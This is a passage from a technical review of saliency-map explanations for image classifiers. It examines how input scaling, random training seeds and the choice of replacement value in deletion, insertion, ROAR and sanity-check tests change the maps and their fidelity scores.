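Medical researchers have compared input scalings in controlled conditions, but not for their effect on explanations. In *Adaptive Normalization Enhances the Generalization of Deep Learning Model*, Singthongchai and Wangkhamhan (2025) trained three convolutional architectures on four public chest X-ray datasets with three kinds of preprocessing, using three random seeds for each of the 36 combinations. They compared min–max scaling, z-scoring with statistics from the whole dataset, and their adaptive pipeline, which crops the image towards the lungs and then adjusts its intensities.

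They measured accuracy, loss and F1. The adaptive pipeline generally did best on three of the datasets. On the fourth, MIMIC-CXR, which combines images from many devices, z-scoring was slightly more accurate. An ablation on children's X-rays separated the steps for one network:

| Preprocessing | F1 |
|---|---|
| Z-score with dataset statistics | 0.85 |
| Cropping only | 0.86 |
| Intensity adjustment only | 0.88 |
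| Both | 0.89 |

The intensity adjustment, which the paper calls histogram standardisation, is just per-image z-scoring followed by a fixed rescaling. It subtracts each image's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and converts the result to a mean of 121.8 and a standard deviation of 57.1. The rise from 0.85 to 0.88 is therefore evidence that per-image statistics can help a classifier, at least on one dataset with one network.

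Singthongchai and Wangkhamhan's study provides no evidence about saliency maps. They mention Grad-CAM only as a method that future work could use to study how normalisation affects the salient features. Yet they conclude that the gains reflect "more consistent localization of the lung fields", which none of their measurements tests. Cropping does make the lungs fill more of the image, and that alone would probably make a heatmap overlap them more often, because there would be less neck and shoulder to highlight.

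### Variation between training seeds

Maps also differ between networks trained on identical data, as they did for the electrocardiogram classifiers in *Signal or noise?*. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured how much maps vary between networks that differ only in random choices made during training. In one experiment they trained 30 ResNet18 networks on Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten classes. All the networks had similar accuracy, between 87.4% and 89.1%. For each image, they computed the average map $\mu$ over the networks and the standard deviation $s$ at each pixel, and then the signal-to-noise ratio

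$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert s\rVert}$$

For input gradients, the ratio averaged 0.589, so the variation between networks was 70% larger than the map they had in common. In some examples, picked by hand for their variability, two networks highlighted almost entirely different areas. The ratio was 0.695 for integrated gradients and 0.386 for SHAP. Grad-CAM at the last layer was the least affected, with a ratio of 2.363, but its maps still varied enough that those from two networks could lead to different interpretations of the same photograph.

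We can use these ratios to estimate roughly how many networks a scaling experiment needs. If a researcher trains $n$ networks on each version of the data and subtracts one average map from the other, the random part of the difference is about $\sqrt{2/n}/\mathrm{SNR}$ times the size of the average map.

| Method | 1 network per scaling | 3 networks | 30 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 2.40 | 1.39 | 0.44 |
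| Integrated gradients | 2.03 | 1.17 | 0.37 |
| SHAP | 3.66 | 2.12 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

An applied paper would usually train only one network per scaling. Two Grad-CAM maps would then typically differ by 60% of the average map's size by chance alone. Three seeds, as in the chest X-ray study, may be enough to compare F1 scores, but only the largest effects on a pixel-level map would be detectable.

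Using the same starting weights for both scalings does not solve this. When Woerl and colleagues fixed the starting weights and varied only the rest of training, the ratio for ResNet18 rose from 0.694 to 0.830, but the maps still disagreed about where the important features were. They also compared two kinds of normalisation layer inside the network. The ratio was 0.694 with batch normalisation, which uses statistics from a whole batch of images during training, and 0.702 with instance normalisation, which uses each image's own statistics. Input normalisation is a different step, but this is their closest test of whether normalisation makes maps more consistent between networks, and the choice of layer made hardly any difference.

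This doesn't mean that the individual maps are unfaithful. Woerl and colleagues wanted to learn about the data, such as which tissue patterns predict a tumour's growth, and for that purpose a map feature that comes from one network's random initialisation is noise. But a developer checking one network before it is used in a hospital may need the map to show that feature. Averaging maps over 30 networks raises the signal-to-noise ratio about 5.5-fold, but the averaged map doesn't describe any single network.

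Later studies have found the same problem in different settings. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) used gradient saliency to select biological features related to heat stress in corals. When only the random seed changed, the selected sets had a stability index between 0.00 and 0.06, no better than random selection, while a t-test gave the same features every time. Keeping the starting weights and changing the training samples gave more overlap, between 0.13 and 0.30. This is an extreme case because there were so few samples. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) trained five networks per course to predict students' results and found that a new seed for the network changed the importance scores far more than a new seed for the explanation method.

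Explanations can vary in kind as well as degree. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) trained vision transformers in controlled experiments and classified their explanation patterns as aligned, inverted or unexplainable. The training data made some patterns more likely, but in one configuration, training with three different seeds produced all three patterns.

Coarser comparisons are more stable across seeds. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides images into regions and correlates the regions' scores between models. These correlations stayed mostly stable over several seeds, even though individual maps can vary. *CASE* (2025) retrained a DenseNet-201 with five seeds and ranked saliency methods by how much their maps changed from one class to another, and the ranking stayed consistent. A study of input scaling could therefore use fewer networks if it compared scores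 for whole regions or whole methods. It would need to report how much the results vary between seeds within each scaling, alongside the difference between scalings.

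## Why fidelity scores depend on scale and replacement value

The usual tests score a saliency map by overwriting the parts of the input it ranks highest, so the score depends on the replacement value, the value written in their place. Changing the input scaling can change the replacement value without anyone noticing.

### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the deletion and insertion tests, which Kim and colleagues combined in their DiffID score. Deletion overwrites the pixels in order of saliency until the whole image is gone. Its score is the area under the curve of the network's probability for the class it originally predicted, and lower is better. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement values and restores the original pixels in the same order, and a higher score is better. Both tests use only the order of the pixels, so rescaling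 a finished heatmap does not affect them.

Petsiuk and colleagues started the insertion test from a blurred copy of the image, because a sharp-edged patch on a plain background can create false evidence. The network might, for example, classify an oval patch as a balloon. For the deletion test they replaced pixels with a constant value, because a network can often infer what is in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

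In code, the constant is often zero. The table shows the effect of replacing two pixels with zero, on the original scale of 0 to 255. The pixels come from a dataset with a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 40.

| Original pixel | Zero written on 0-to-1 pixels | Zero written on z-scored pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (bright tissue) | 0, a change of −200 | 120, a change of −80 |
| 0 (black background) | 0, no change | 120, a change of +120 |

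If pixels are scaled from 0 to 1, deleting the black background of a brain scan by setting it to zero changes nothing, so a saliency map that ranks the background first gets a poor score. With z-scored pixels, zero is the mean intensity, so the same deletion creates grey patches around the head and changes those pixels more than it would change the tissue. The patches may change the network's output a lot, and the test would count that change as evidence that the background mattered.

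### Rankings that change with the replacement value

*Back to the Baseline* measured how much the choice of replacement, which it calls a baseline, matters. In its deletion tests, it compared more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 classifier, using over 2,000 ImageNet images. The replacements included zero, the dataset's mean colour, random noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed so much with the replacement that a researcher could favour a particular method through the choice of replacement.

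The insertion test gave steadier rankings across 11 replacement schemes and 14,000 explanations, but about 80% of its score came from images unlike the training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from images closer to that data. Insertion begins with an image made up entirely of replacement values, so the maps that get the network out of this unfamiliar state fastest score highest. The rankings may agree because they all measure how fast the maps do this. On a vision transformer, insertion was somewhat less steady and deletion was as unreliable as before.

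*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion for a similar reason, since deletion tests the network near the real image. The paper also found that sharper maps tend to do better at deletion and more spread-out maps at insertion.

Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score does not solve the problem. *Back to the Baseline* tested this with 10 replacement values and 12 methods, and the rankings still depended on the replacement value. DiffID uses the same subtraction.

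A good replacement should remove information without making the image unlike those the network was trained on. *Back to the Baseline* measured the removal of information by the fall in the network's class scores, and the unfamiliarity of the image by its distance to the nearest training example in the network's internal features. None of the standard replacements did well on both measures. Several did not even work as blank inputs, because the network confidently assigned a class to an image made only of the replacement.

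The paper's replacement is an image generated separately for each network. An optimiser adjusts the image until the activations entering the network's last layer are as close to zero as possible, while keeping the mix of coarse and fine detail typical of the dataset. Using this image removes more information than the standard replacements while staying closer to the training data. The paper rejects replacements that a generative model produces to fit each photograph, because if a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, such a model would replace the snow with more snow.

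The optimiser's target does not depend on the input coding, although the replacement image it finds might. A better trade-off doesn't prove that the resulting ranking of methods is correct. Two networks scored this way will usually have different replacement images.

### Why a linear model favours the matching zero

*Back to the Baseline* proves that, for linear models, which methods score best on a deletion test depends on how the test changes the features. If the test replaces features with zero, the methods with the best deletion scores are gradient times input, integrated gradients from zero, and any others that give the same ranking. If it instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to the features, the result favours raw gradients and SmoothGrad.

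The first result is easy to derive and extend. If the model's weights are $w_i$ and the test replaces $x_i$ with $c_i$, the output falls by

$$w_i\,(x_i-c_i)$$

Deleted features stay deleted, so the area under the deletion curve is smallest when features are deleted in order of how much they lower the output, largest first. In a linear model, the drop from replacing a feature with $c$ is exactly its integrated gradients attribution for a baseline of $c$. The integrated gradients map therefore gets the best deletion score when its baseline equals the test's replacement value.

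The second result needs a correction. Noise between 0 and 1 averages 0.5, so adding it to feature $i$ raises the output by $w_i/2$ on average. Deleting the features with the largest weights first is then the best order if the test gives higher scores for larger changes in the output, but the worst if it gives higher scores for larger falls, as the deletion test does. In both cases, the best order depends on the weights and not on the input values, so the contrast with zero replacement still holds.

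Normalisation changes which feature the test ranks first for the household in the drinks example, whose predicted spending is $16.50. In raw units, replacing temperature with zero lowers the prediction by $10.50 and replacing income with zero lowers it by $6.00, so temperature ranks first. After z-scoring, the same replacements lower it by $0.50 and $1.00, so income ranks first. The table gives the deletion score for each order, which is the average prediction after the first and second deletions (lower is better).

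| Order of deletion | Writing zero in raw units | Writing zero after z-scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, then income | $3.00 | $15.50 |
| Income, then temperature | $5.25 | $15.25 |

A map that compares this household with the average one ranks income first in any units. That order scores worse than the other in raw units but better after z-scoring, although the model and the map are unchanged. The test has changed, because its replacement value of zero now represents the average household, which is also the map's point of comparison.

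Gradient times input produces the better order in both columns, but the two orders are opposite, because its zero point moves with the test's. If normalising the data improves a deletion score, the improvement may therefore only show that the map and the test share a zero point.

Tests that add noise also depend on the unit, because noise between 0 and 1 adds at most one degree or one dollar to a raw input, but up to one standard deviation to a z-scored input.

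A fair comparison of two scalings would choose the replacement value in original units, such as a particular grey, and convert it for each pipeline. If the networks are equivalent, any difference in score must then come from how each map ranks the pixels. Repeating the test with several replacement values would show whether the same scaling scores higher each time.

### Retraining after removal

Images with overwritten pixels are unfamiliar to the network, so its output may fall even if those pixels did not matter. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a test called ROAR (remove and retrain) to separate this effect from the loss of useful information. ROAR overwrites the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures how far accuracy falls.

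An ImageNet classifier was right only 0.5% of the time when 90% of pixels were removed at random, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.5%, compared with 76.7% on intact images. Most of the first network's drop in accuracy therefore came from the images being unlike its training data. Hooker and colleagues found that, with retraining, raw gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking of pixels. Two variants of SmoothGrad, one that squares the noisy gradients before averaging and one that takes their variance, did far better.

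Retraining also makes the zero point matter less. If a shop replaces every household's temperature in the drinks data with a constant and refits the model, any constant works equally well, because the new model adjusts its intercept to account for it. If temperature and income vary independently, losing temperature adds 6.25 to the average squared error and losing income adds 16, whatever units the two inputs are measured in. Income therefore matters more, but this result describes the whole dataset rather than one household.

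In images, the removed pixels differ from one picture to the next, so the constant can matter again. The original test replaces them with each colour channel's mean, but later papers describe it as using zero, which is the same only if the data are centred on those means. The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If the area removed from pictures of birds is always bird-shaped, the new network can learn that shape. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted this cue, and *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) reduced it by filling the gaps with noisy interpolated values, which are harder to tell from real pixels. With this filling, results with and without retraining agreed well enough that the 2022 paper dropped retraining from its test, called ROAD.

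Both tests also favour blurry maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) blurred finished maps, which cannot add information about the network. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. This is because removing connected regions does more damage than removing scattered pixels. On a set of bird photographs, removing half of the pixels at random left a retrained network with 71% accuracy, but removing one random rectangle of the same area left it with 28%.

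Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy is another difficulty. If two features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until both are removed. The retrained network is also not the one the map was meant to explain.

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, point out that ROAR scores depend on the coordinates used for the data. If two classes differ slightly in many pixels, ROAR must erase all of them, but in rotated coordinates the difference might lie entirely along one axis. Their alternative moves each image opposite to its attribution, then uses a generative model to make the result look realistic. This removes the dependence on pixel axes, but for raw gradients the direction still depends on units. In the drinks example, a step along the raw gradient changes temperature by 0.5 degrees for every 0.0001 dollars of income. After z-scoring,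 a gradient step changes temperature by 12.5 degrees for every 160,000 dollars.

Some networks, such as vision transformers, need no replacement value. A vision transformer processes an image as separate patches, so a test can leave patches out, and the question of what zero represents does not arise. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) retrained two networks with half of the patches missing and found that retraining mattered for a convolutional network with blacked-out patches but was unnecessary for a transformer with dropped patches.

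### Randomising the weights

Another kind of test changes the network instead of the image. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back, and compares the map at each stage with the original. A map that hardly changes cannot reflect what the network learned, so the test catches a method that returns the same central blob for every image. Raw gradients and Grad-CAM passed, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed.

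The results for gradient times input and integrated gradients depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. As the network was randomised, rank correlations between signed scores fell to zero almost immediately, but with absolute values the maps stayed similar, and the outline of a bird remained visible after much of the network was random. Both methods multiply gradients by the input, and the input's structure dominates the product. This is especially true of MNIST digits, where the background is coded as zero and therefore scores zero in both trained and random networks. Z-scoring would give the background non-zero values and remove this source of agreement, so it could improve a method's result without making the method more sensitive to the weights.

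Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, give two reasons not to rank methods by the randomisation test. First, maps of pure noise get excellent scores, because two noise maps never resemble each other. Second, randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. In a ResNet-34, for example, class scores were still clearly correlated with their original values after some layers were randomised. Guided backpropagation did badly on the randomisation test but clearly beat raw gradients when Binder and colleagues replaced image regions with blurred copies.

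The task also affects whether a saliency method passes a sanity check. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) designed images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and both raw gradients and guided backpropagation passed. In a study of crop disease, *FedXCrop* (2026), SmoothGrad maps still had a correlation of 0.75 with the originals after the classifier layer was randomised, compared with 0.39 for Grad-CAM. Sarpong and Commey call such checks necessary but not sufficient.

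### Data with known effects

Researchers who create the data themselves know which features matter, so they can check a saliency map directly and need no replacement value. Koenen and Wright did this in simulations with three input scalings. Hooker and colleagues checked ROAR on a smaller example with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even when they removed the useless features first, whereas with retraining it fell only once they reached the four informative ones.

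Park and colleagues consider such benchmarks precise but applicable only in very limited settings. The benchmarks' correct answers also describe the data, so they may not match what the network learned.

This is a bigger problem when an expert's outline is treated as the right answer. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, compared maps from 11 networks with outlines of lung disease and of pets. Some networks predicted well although almost none of their attribution fell inside the outlines. Their low overlap scores could mean either that the maps were wrong or that the networks relied on something outside the outlines.

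### More stable, less faithful

Smoothing a saliency map can raise its stability while lowering its fidelity. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps*, trained two ResNet50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet images and compared their maps for the same test images. They then applied SmoothGrad, using 100 noisy copies of each image and noise equal to 15% of the pixel range. The table shows how closely the two networks' maps agreed, where 1 is a perfect match.

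| Method | Structural similarity, unsmoothed | Smoothed | Overlap of top 500 pixels, unsmoothed | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.270 | 0.326 | 0.085 | 0.163 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.872 | 0.846 | 0.110 | 0.158 |

Smoothing made the two networks' gradient maps more alike, but moved each map further from the same network's unsmoothed map. Ye and Farnia call this distance the fidelity error, and it grew steadily with the amount of noise.

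Suppose one network computes $|x|$ and another computes $|x-0.2|$, where $x$ is a single pixel. At $x=0.1$ their gradients are 1 and −1. With noise of 0.2, the smoothed gradients are about 0.38 and −0.38, so the gap between the networks shrinks from 2 to 0.77. But each smoothed gradient is 0.62 away from its own network's slope, and the two still have opposite signs. Part of the extra stability in a measure of this gap therefore comes from the maps getting weaker. On ImageNet, the overlap of the top pixels also rose. This overlap doesn't depend on the strength of the maps, so its rise indicates that weakening was not the whole effect.

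Distance from the unsmoothed gradient is the right definition of fidelity for very small changes to the input, but a smoothed gradient may better predict the effect of a larger change. On the retraining test, which is a separate check, ordinary SmoothGrad also often did worse than a single gradient map. Ye and Farnia suggest using less smoothing to debug one network's mistake and more to look for patterns that many networks would find.

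Stability also depends on how it is measured. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, trained networks on images altered to mislead them, which made their gradient maps steadier when noise was added to the input. But the maps became less stable relative to changes in the network's output, with this measure worsening from 11.03 to 13.12 on small pictures of clothing (lower is better). Accuracy on unaltered images also fell from 89.9% to 79.9%, so the steadier maps came from networks that had learned something different.
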